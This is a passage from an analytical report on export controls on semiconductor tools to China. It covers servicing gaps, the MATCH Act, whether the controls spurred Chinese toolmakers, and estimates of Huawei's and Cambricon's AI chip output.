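The argument centres on the NXT:1980i because a fab can legally buy one for 28 nm chips and then use it for 7 nm chips. American rules barred sales of it to China's most advanced fabs but not to others, and SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that even some SMIC sites could still receive it. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Chinese fabs have upgraded machines after delivery to improve their performance. The December 2024 rule restricted software that adapts older machines for multi-patterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres expect Chinese programmers to write their own.

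They propose that officials stop relying on what the buyer says the machine is for. Instead, a machine would need a licence if it passed certain technical thresholds, such as one for how accurately it lines up one exposure with the last, and officials would by default refuse a licence for any buyer in China. This would close the gap for new machines but would not affect those China already has.

### Servicing, spare parts and subsystems

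An immersion machine needs specialist maintenance about every six months. In China, ASML's own engineers often do this work, and the company runs a repair centre in Beijing. Japan and the Netherlands have no general ban like the American one on servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs. In 2023 and 2024, ASML asked the US Commerce Department for licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. The department had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but most of what ASML ships from the Netherlands needs no American approval.

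How much Chinese fabs depend on this servicing is uncertain. Patel and colleagues thought that if Washington blocked all equipment and servicing with any American content, existing fabs would be severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months. IO+ estimates that yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months without ASML maintenance. Nobody has tested either estimate, and a fab with a good stock of spare parts would presumably last longer.

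In 2024 Patel and colleagues pointed out that the United States controlled AI chips strictly, the machines that make them less strictly, and the subsystems that go into those machines hardly at all. China could not import an EUV machine, but no export control covered the EUV optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Patel and colleagues argued for restricting fewer than a hundred critical components, including these optics and the precision stages that hold the pattern. A year later SemiAnalysis welcomed the Trump administration's interest in subsystem controls but warned that suppliers in countries without such controls, such as VAT Group in Switzerland, could keep shipping.

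This route is the least documented. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the committee says how many such parts China has bought. Access to components also helps Chinese toolmakers more directly than it helps SMIC, which needs complete machines. If the gap has large effects, they will come later, through machines built in China.

### Second-best machines, small output

One objection is that China has bought inferior machines and produced little with them. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that multi-patterning is slow and wasteful, and they estimate China's current production at only 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

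The House committee's findings support the other side even more. The committee reports that SMIC's advanced capacity has expanded only to a "limited" extent since the US put the company on the Entity List in 2020, while China's share of the market for older chips has kept growing. The Chinese government subsidised both kinds of production, but advanced fabs faced much tighter controls. Advanced chips are also harder to make, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, but the pattern is roughly what Miller would expect.

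SemiAnalysis has also revised its view of what Chinese fabs had achieved. In October 2024, Patel and his colleagues wrote that Huawei was getting few chips from TSMC through intermediaries compared with what SMIC was making for it. Eleven months later, the firm counted more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC and said that SMIC had struggled to get production going. It wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. TSMC, not Chinese fabs, had therefore made a good part of the output that had seemed to show how little the tool controls mattered.

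That correction weakens the claim that China already had large output, but it doesn't show that the machines are useless. A fab needs time to install a lithography machine, match it with other equipment and raise its yield, so most of the roughly 90 machines China bought in 2024 could not have affected the number of AI chips it made that year.

### A disagreement about the next few years

The two sides largely agree about the past. Both accept that denying China EUV worked, that China has produced few AI chips, and that Dutch and Japanese companies have sold it a great deal of equipment. McGuire complained to Congress about those sales too, and SemiAnalysis concluded in 2025 that export controls had been effective in limiting Chinese chip production.

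Forecasts differ on how fast production can grow. SemiAnalysis estimated, conservatively in its view, that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of dies a year if all of it went to Huawei's AI chips, but SMIC has other customers, and SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit the number of finished chips. Still, its forecast leaves room for far more than the 2 million chips that McGuire took as his median assumption for 2027.

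Both could be right about their main points, because China could make several times as many AI chips as it does now and still be far behind Nvidia. Eighty thousand wafers a month is 960,000 a year, less than a tenth of the 11 million that McGuire thought Huawei would need to match Nvidia.

Like Miller, those who see a loophole assume that access to tools decides how much China makes. The House committee claims that advanced production in China would "grind to a halt" without the five toolmakers. The two sides disagree about how much access the controls have taken away. If SMIC's output grows quickly on immersion machines, the controls will have limited how advanced its chips are but only briefly limited how many it can make. If its output stays low even though it has the machines, low yields or a shortage of some other tool would be a better explanation than a shortage of lithography machines.

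### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The sponsors include the Republicans John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, and Pete Ricketts, and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The bill targets three of the gaps: legal sales of immersion machines, the servicing of machines already in China, and the delay before allies follow American rules.

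According to IO+, allied governments, especially the Dutch and the Japanese, would have 150 days to bring their rules into line with Washington's. If they did not, the Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. This would include ASML's machines, because their light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. ASML would then have to stop delivering immersion machines to China and providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts for those already there.

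The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales. A fab with three years' worth of stockpiled machines can ignore a sales ban for some time, but it can't get years of servicing from ASML's engineers in advance. Critics quoted by IO+ are less sure that a servicing ban would work, because Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them.

The Dutch government objects mainly because it wants to decide for itself, case by case, what Dutch companies may export, and to coordinate with allies voluntarily. It also fears that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines while hurting European industry. ASML could be unable to obey both Washington and Beijing. IO+ reported that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign firm risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. Some critics add that Washington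 is asking ASML to give up sales while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. The usual estimate is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in lost service revenue, but Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15%. That would be more than €6 billion of this year's expected sales of about €44 billion, so his figure presumably includes lost machine sales to Chinese customers. J.P. Morgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a news report from Taiwan.

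As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law. 葉 reported that its supporters in Congress were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorization act for 2027 and hoped for a final vote before the holiday recess. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed. European officials complained to the White House, which replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

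## The case that the controls strengthened China's chip industry

The Dutch government fears that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own machines. Some analysts think the existing controls have already done so. They argue that foreign machines and chips were so good that Chinese companies had little reason to buy local ones until the US restricted sales, which brought Chinese suppliers customers, money and a sense of urgency. If they are right, the tool controls may have cut China's chip output for a few years only to raise it later.

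### Who makes the argument, and about which controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025) that "rather than slowing China's ascent, the U.S. government is hastening it." It argued that a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has a stronger incentive to replace them, and that its Chinese suppliers have a larger market. It also said that American firms lose revenue they would have spent on research.

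But ITIF was attacking the controls on chips, which Washington had just extended to Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the earlier rules. It praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to withhold advanced chipmaking tools, above all EUV machines, and wanted President Trump to keep those restrictions. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it wrote. ITIF is therefore closer to Miller than to his critics on tools.

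Later evidence has also weakened ITIF's main example, Huawei's Ascend chips. ITIF wrote that Huawei moved production of the chips from TSMC to mainland China after the American restrictions, and was making a slightly better version there by 2022. But TSMC was making dies in Taiwan for a shell company that worked with Huawei, and these accounted for much of Huawei's apparent recovery.

ITIF also quoted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Huang was describing the size of the gap and did not say what had narrowed it. He also had a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restriction.

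Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell extend the argument to chipmaking tools in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They write that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and machines, but the companies resisted because foreign products were better, until the risk of being cut off changed their minds. The three accept that the tool controls have so far kept China from going beyond 7 nm, but doubt that the advantage will last.

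Chinese commentators tend to give the controls less credit for strengthening the industry. Ma (2026) quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing technology institute, in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Xiang called the replacement of foreign chips "an unstoppable trend" whether the United States tightens its controls or eases them. If he is right, the replacement would continue without the controls, and they matter less than their American critics think.

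In March 2026, however, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and a design-software company jointly called China's chipmaking tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). They were asking for national consolidation of the industry, so they had a reason to stress its faults.

### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

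Any effect of the tool controls should appear first in what the fabs buy. Gregory Allen collected market data up to 2023 for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and others have published later figures.

| Period | Chinese-made share of tool purchases in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 controls | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% (Bernstein's estimate: 15%) | Allen |
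| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | China's semiconductor industry association, cited by Tom's Hardware |

The rise is large, but the rows probably do not all measure the same thing. Allen's figure covers every customer operating in China, which would include foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's. The 2024 figure looks high. The five leading foreign toolmakers sold $38 billion to Chinese customers that year, and Tom's Hardware puts China's total spending on fab equipment at $49.5 billion. That would leave 23% of the spending for all other suppliers, Chinese and foreign, unless much of the $38 billion paid for servicing and parts.

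Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market can also rise because purchases of foreign tools fall. Allen suggested that the rush to stockpile foreign machines had temporarily held back demand for Chinese ones, so the local share would recover once the rush ended. But if sales of Chinese tools had stayed flat, purchases of foreign tools would have had to fall by nearly 40% in 2025 to lift the local share from 25% to 35%. ASML's sales to China stayed high that year and Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly, so at least part of the increase came from higher sales of Chinese tools.

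Naura, the largest of them, makes etching and deposition machines and furnaces. Its revenue was 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, its sales for 2025 would be about six times those of 2020, an average growth of about 43% a year. Some of this revenue comes from equipment for making solar cells and batteries rather than chips. Naura grew by 30% in the first half of 2025, so its growth had slowed by the time the local share of the market jumped, as tends to happen when a company gets bigger. AMEC, a smaller company that specialises in etching, increased its revenue by 44% in the first half of 2025, to 5 billion yuan, and by more than 30% over the whole year.

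Chinese toolmakers are strongest in the easier steps. They supply about half of the machines for cleaning wafers and stripping off the light-sensitive coating, and just over 40% of those for etching and deposition. Their share is 25% in measuring equipment and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines serve older chips or packaging. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, and Shivakumar and colleagues think the overall gains probably come from such older processes. Huawei's AI chips need 7 nm lines, though. Reuters reported in *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (December 2025) that Naura was testing its etching machines on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines and had recently put them to use at 14 nm.

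The same article has the best direct evidence that tool controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers. A former Naura employee said that fabs like SMIC used to prefer American equipment and would hardly give Chinese firms a chance. After the 2023 restrictions, they "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers". The servicing ban also opened a market for replacement parts. When Lam could no longer maintain some of its machines in Chinese memory fabs, Naura developed replacements for a part that holds the wafer in place and wears out.

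Chinese officials now require chipmakers that want to build or expand a fab to prove that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, but three people familiar with the matter told Reuters about it. It pushes fabs towards Chinese suppliers even where American, Japanese and European machines are still for sale. Officials relax it for advanced lines because Chinese toolmakers cannot yet supply everything those lines need, so it is strongest for older chips, where the tool controls are weakest. The rule is Beijing's own policy, though Beijing might never have issued it without the controls.

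### Self-reliance before and after 2018

Allen's reply to the critics is that China was trying to get rid of foreign chipmaking tools long before Washington restricted them. He dates the new era of controls to April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. A Chinese government plan of 2006 had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015 a technical roadmap for the industrial policy Made in China 2025 set deadlines for tools:

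- Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020
- Chinese suppliers to provide 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes before 2025
- a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025
- a Chinese EUV machine before 2030

This shows that the controls did not give Beijing the goal. It is weaker evidence against the argument of Shivakumar and colleagues, who also call the goal long-standing and argue that the controls made Chinese companies cooperate with it. Their argument depends on whether spending and adoption sped up after 2018 or 2022.

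The evidence on spending is ambiguous. China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ITIF. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Fundraising appears to have accelerated after each American action, but only one round came before 2018, which is too few to show how the fund would have grown otherwise. Miller himself has suggested that China probably spent the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act, a $52.7 billion programme, almost every year from 2014.

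Allen has better data on research. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers has grown extremely fast since 2015, though somewhat more slowly since 2021, and there was no visible jump after the rules of October 2022. But his figures leave out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, and the toolmaking businesses linked to Huawei, because they don't publish accounts. Those companies have done much of the most urgent work of recent years.

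Some companies did change course after 2018. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, but it feared that controls would come and turned to Chinese toolmakers to prepare. Allen accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies want local tools more, but he denies that this is enough.

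Allen's reply is weakest on adoption. The local share of tool purchases stayed low through 2021, after seven years of heavy subsidy, and rose sharply only after 2023. The former Naura employee puts the change at about the same time. Allen's market data stop at 2023, so he could not have seen the rise. In September 2024, Bernstein still thought China might miss its targets for chipmaking equipment. Shivakumar and colleagues now say China has beaten its 30% target. If they mean the target in the 2015 roadmap, the comparison is unfair, because that target was for 20–14 nm equipment and the 35% figure covers tools for all chips.

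Allen also argues by analogy that if the United States let China buy American nuclear submarines, China would buy and copy them but keep funding its own submarine industry, because it could never trust the sales to continue. This is persuasive as an account of Beijing's intentions, but a navy buys what its government tells it to buy, while SMIC had customers to satisfy. For years SMIC chose American machines over Chinese ones despite the official policy, and the controls took away much of its freedom to do so.

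The controls also took help away from Chinese toolmakers. Before October 2022, a Chinese toolmaker could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers trained the staff of Chinese fabs. Industry sources told CSIS that they sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes for the fabs. Allen thinks the loss of this help may explain why Chinese toolmakers' growth has slowed. If he is right, the controls gave Chinese toolmakers more customers and made their machines harder to improve.

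### An immersion machine behind schedule

The 2015 roadmap called for China to have its own immersion DUV machine before 2025, but production began in 2026. Potkin identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (28 July 2026). The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines, which still need testing.

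Aishengna took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025. The Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008. Tom's Hardware reported that the trial was probably at an early stage, with the machine perhaps printing its first patterns, and that the aim was to use Chinese immersion machines on production lines from 2027.

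Huawei's role is some of the strongest evidence that the controls helped. The company is investing in lithography suppliers across China and helping them get their machines into fabs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new lithography machine improves only if a fab agrees to run wafers through it, and no fab wants to do that while it can rely on ASML. Huawei has the money and influence to persuade one, and losing access to TSMC gave it a strong reason to try.

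The machine depends on foreign parts. It uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although the German company says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Tom's Hardware reports that many of the critical parts come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited this year's production to about five machines. Tighter controls on components could therefore still slow production.

Five machines are also very few compared with the roughly 90 immersion machines that China bought from ASML in 2024. Nobody has published how many wafers an hour the Chinese machine can process or how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next, and multi-patterning depends on that accuracy. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because a handful of machines sent out for testing is not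 commercial scale, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, presented the July announcement as an embarrassment for it.

SMEE has made more progress with older technology. It told an audience in November 2026 that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines were Chinese and that the machines were entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. The model it displayed is a dry machine, which cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has put it to use.

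### The EUV prototype

The EUV lithography machine should be the best case for the argument from urgency, because it is the one machine that Chinese chipmakers could not buy at all. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a team in Shenzhen, which includes former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. It was generating EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

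The timing of the prototype project fits this argument. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort. In 2019, the year the Dutch licence for SMIC's machine lapsed, China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Huawei coordinates the project across a network of companies and state institutes, with thousands of engineers.

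The project looks less like an acceleration when compared with the 2015 roadmap, which called for a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. The government now wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will get its EUV machine no earlier than it planned before the controls. The plan may have been too optimistic, though, in which case keeping to it would be an achievement.

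The builders depend on foreign parts here as well. They salvage components from old ASML machines and use restricted ones from Nikon and Canon, and they struggle most with optics of the kind Zeiss makes. ASML took nearly two decades, but China can probably be quicker because it is copying a design known to work.

Three of Reuters' sources also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. At least two of the three are closely familiar with the EUV project and have no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. They describe a net loss for China's chip industry so far.

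News since then has been modest. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of it was made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that its output was 15 watts and that it was three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's production machines.

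South Korean specialists interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that China publicises its prototypes partly to convince Washington that the restrictions are pointless. If so, Beijing benefits from the claim that controls strengthen China, which is a reason to give production data more weight than announcements.

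### SMIC's profits and its protected market

James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argued in August that American sanctions had given SMIC a captive AI market. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, 33.9% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Its gross margin rose from 22.0% to 29.9%, and its operating profit doubled to $710 million. Net profit was $428 million, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. It was 10.6% lower than in the second quarter, but only because investment funds in which SMIC holds stakes had lost value.

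The accounts do not show how much of this came from AI processors, because SMIC sorts its sales by use, into phones, computers, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars. Consumer electronics is the largest group, at 40.6%. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the stronger-than-expected AI demand to power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers. These chips are used alongside AI processors in servers, and most do not need a 7 nm process. Zhao also said that the whole industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, so part of SMIC's success comes from a boom unrelated to sanctions.

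SMIC's fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter. A company that can sell nearly everything it makes has little need for more protection from foreign competition, but it would benefit from more machines. However, the figure covers all of SMIC's fabs, and the advanced ones may not have been equally full.

The chip controls created the protected market for AI chips by keeping Nvidia's best processors out. The tool controls did not contribute directly, and Beijing now maintains part of the protection itself. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308, the Chinese government encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Shivakumar and colleagues add that it was reportedly planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips that Chinese firms may import. Beijing's discouragement may help explain why American records list so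 many approved chips as not shipped. Beijing has also told Chinese telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

If Washington had blocked Nvidia's chips but let SMIC buy any machine it wanted, Huawei and SMIC would have had the same protected market and better equipment to serve it. SMIC's profits are therefore not evidence that the tool controls helped it. Only the demand for Chinese-made tools follows directly from those controls, and it mainly benefits Naura, AMEC and the lithography start-ups.

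### What would count as a net gain

When a fab buys an etching machine from Naura instead of Lam, Naura's revenue and the Chinese share of the tool market rise, but the fab makes no more chips. If the Chinese machine is slower or spoils more wafers, the fab makes fewer. Chinese toolmakers can therefore grow rapidly while the controls are reducing China's output of chips.

The controls strengthened China's chip production only if China makes more chips than it would have made with unrestricted access to foreign tools. Faster growth than before is not enough. For example, a hypothetical fab might triple its output from 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month using mostly Chinese equipment. If it would have reached 50,000 with unrestricted access to foreign machines, the controls have reduced its output by 20,000 wafers a month.

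One persuasive sign of a gain would be a Chinese fab choosing a Chinese machine over a foreign one it was free to buy, and getting as many good wafers from it. Such cases are hard to find because, under the 50% rule, a fab may buy a Chinese machine even if it would have preferred a foreign one. Published yields from a 7 nm line running mainly on Chinese tools would be better evidence, but Naura's etching machines are still on trial at 7 nm, and nobody has released production figures for the immersion machine.

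A future gain is more plausible. As Potkin points out, a working Chinese immersion machine would give fabs an alternative if Western governments restricted sales or servicing further. The MATCH Act would make that alternative more valuable. But China needs it mainly because the controls exist, and it would limit the damage from future restrictions without recovering the chips already lost to earlier ones. For China to gain overall, its own machines would have to become better, cheaper or more plentiful than those that ASML and the others would have sold it, by enough to make up for what it lost in the meantime.

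## How many AI chips China makes

Estimating how many chips the controls have prevented China from making requires knowing how many it makes, but neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes a count. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 4 million. Much of that spread arises because some sources count single dies and others count finished chips, and because some cover only Huawei while others cover every company selling in China. It is harder to find out how many of the chips came from Chinese fabs, because TSMC made much of the silicon Huawei used.

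### Before 2024

Few published estimates cover the years before 2024. *Methodology*, the notes to the research group Epoch AI's dataset on AI chip sales, starts the Huawei series in 2024 because analysts paid less attention to earlier years and most of Huawei's Ascend chips probably date from 2024 or later.

Little of the earlier output would count as Chinese production anyway. McGuire says Huawei made no AI chips after losing access to TSMC until 2024. Cambricon also relied on TSMC, which made its Siyuan 290 on a 7 nm process, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The newer Siyuan 590 reportedly went into volume production in the third quarter of 2024, probably at SMIC. SMIC began making more of Huawei's Ascend dies in the same quarter, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. So Chinese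 fabs apparently did not make large AI chips in volume until mid-2024, five years after the Dutch licence for SMIC's EUV machine lapsed.

### Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025

The lowest estimate for 2025 is Lutnick's 200,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the same number to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

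Three months later SemiAnalysis called that number far too low. It estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the older 910B, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the stronger 910C. Most other analysts gave similar figures. For 2024, the Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000 910Bs and the research firm Bernstein 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, Bernstein expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. According to Wccftech, the Japanese bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000 chips from the 910 series that year.

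Epoch AI combined these estimates to get its own figures of about 450,000 for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025. For the 910C it relies on SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers more detailed, so the two totals for 2025 do not confirm each other. The market research firm IDC provides better confirmation because it tallied shipments after the year ended. Huawei shipped about 812,000 accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to the IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

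The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is therefore much too low as a total, but it could be right for a narrower category of chips. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. Taken literally, that would make 200,000 too high, because such chips need Chinese memory and CXMT had shipped hardly any HBM by September 2025. The figure makes more sense as a count of chips with logic dies made in China. Kessler's word "capacity" fits this reading, since using stockpiled TSMC dies takes up none of SMIC's capacity.

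McGuire's December article, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also reports that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025 because it lacked enough HBM. SemiAnalysis's own figure for 2025 is 805,000. Its lower forecast, 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei would by then have only CXMT's memory. McGuire seems to have applied the 2026 forecast to 2025 and slightly widened the range.

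Because of this slip, he presented 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, when SemiAnalysis had already published that number as its main forecast. His conclusion about Nvidia still holds, because he also ran the calculation with 800,000 chips and Huawei reached only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon's shares trade in Shanghai, and its annual report says how many chips it makes, so its numbers come closest to a real count. The company produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Production had grown by 409.84%, from which Epoch AI works back to 2024:

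127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,042

Some of Cambricon's products are small, cheap processors for devices outside data centres. To exclude them from its 2025 count, Epoch AI starts with Cambricon's 2024 sales of about 38,900 chips. It treats 25,042 of these as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 as small processors, which gives revenue of 471 yuan per small processor. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of revenue from small processors in 2025 would represent about 7,200 of them. Subtracting these from total sales leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

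The first step is the weak point because the production figure of 25,042 covers all of Cambricon's products, and Epoch AI counts all of them as Siyuan 590s. Independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 shipments in 2024 support that choice, and an error of a few thousand would barely change the result for 2025.

During 2025, J.P. Morgan expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC that year, 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested. The actual number for 2025 was about four times the forecast. Cambricon wants to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

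### Forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026: 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. The 950PR figure is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and demand is likely to exceed it. The other two figures come from a model of how much memory Huawei can obtain. They include chips with smuggled memory, a part of the estimate that Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

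Huawei's shipments so far are compatible with a total of 1.5 million in 2026. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in China in the first half of the year, up 86% on a year earlier, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). That is about twice what SemiAnalysis had forecast for the whole year. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. IDC's figures imply a similar increase during 2025, from about 308,000 in the first half to 504,000 in the second.

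Huawei's revenue forecast suggests a somewhat lower total. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. If the average price stayed the same, that would mean about 1.3 million chips. But the average price may well have fallen, because the 950PR doesn't use expensive HBM.

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, compared with up to 1 million in 2025, citing people familiar with the matter (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecast in April that Chinese companies would together ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and that Huawei would account for more than half.

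By far the largest estimate came from an expert on a call hosted by Deutsche Bank. In July, Zafar (2026) reported in *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* that shipments of Chinese domestic chips could reach 5 million units in 2026. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* adds that the expert put 2025 shipments at 4 million and expected the domestic share to rise from about 40% to more than 50%.

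These figures almost certainly describe the whole Chinese market, including imports. IDC's total for 2025 was also about 4 million cards, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. The Chinese share was 41%, matching the expert's figure. IDC also expects the market to grow by 19% in 2026, to nearly 4.8 million cards. On this reading, the expert's forecast for Chinese companies is a little over 2.5 million chips. Goldman Sachs likewise expected Chinese companies to pass half of the market in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026).

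ProPakistani reports that J.P. Morgan expects shipments of Chinese AI chips to grow from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million by 2028. If Chinese companies really shipped 5 million in 2026, they would be two years ahead of that forecast.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | No usable estimate | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 507,000 | Huawei chips shipped | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Its own supply-chain data |
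| 2024 | About 450,000 | Huawei chips | Epoch AI, 2026 | Synthesis of analysts' estimates |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | Cambricon's Siyuan 590 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Worked back from annual report |
| 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's production capacity | Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law, June 2025 | Official assessment |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Huawei chips shipped | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Forecast from supply-chain data |
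| 2025 | About 800,000 | Huawei chips | Epoch AI, 2026 | Synthesis of analysts' estimates |
| 2025 | About 812,000 | Huawei cards shipped in China | IDC, in Khaleej Times, 2026 | Tally after the year's end |
| 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Huawei dies, stock included | Bloomberg, in Gulf News, September 2025 | Unnamed sources |
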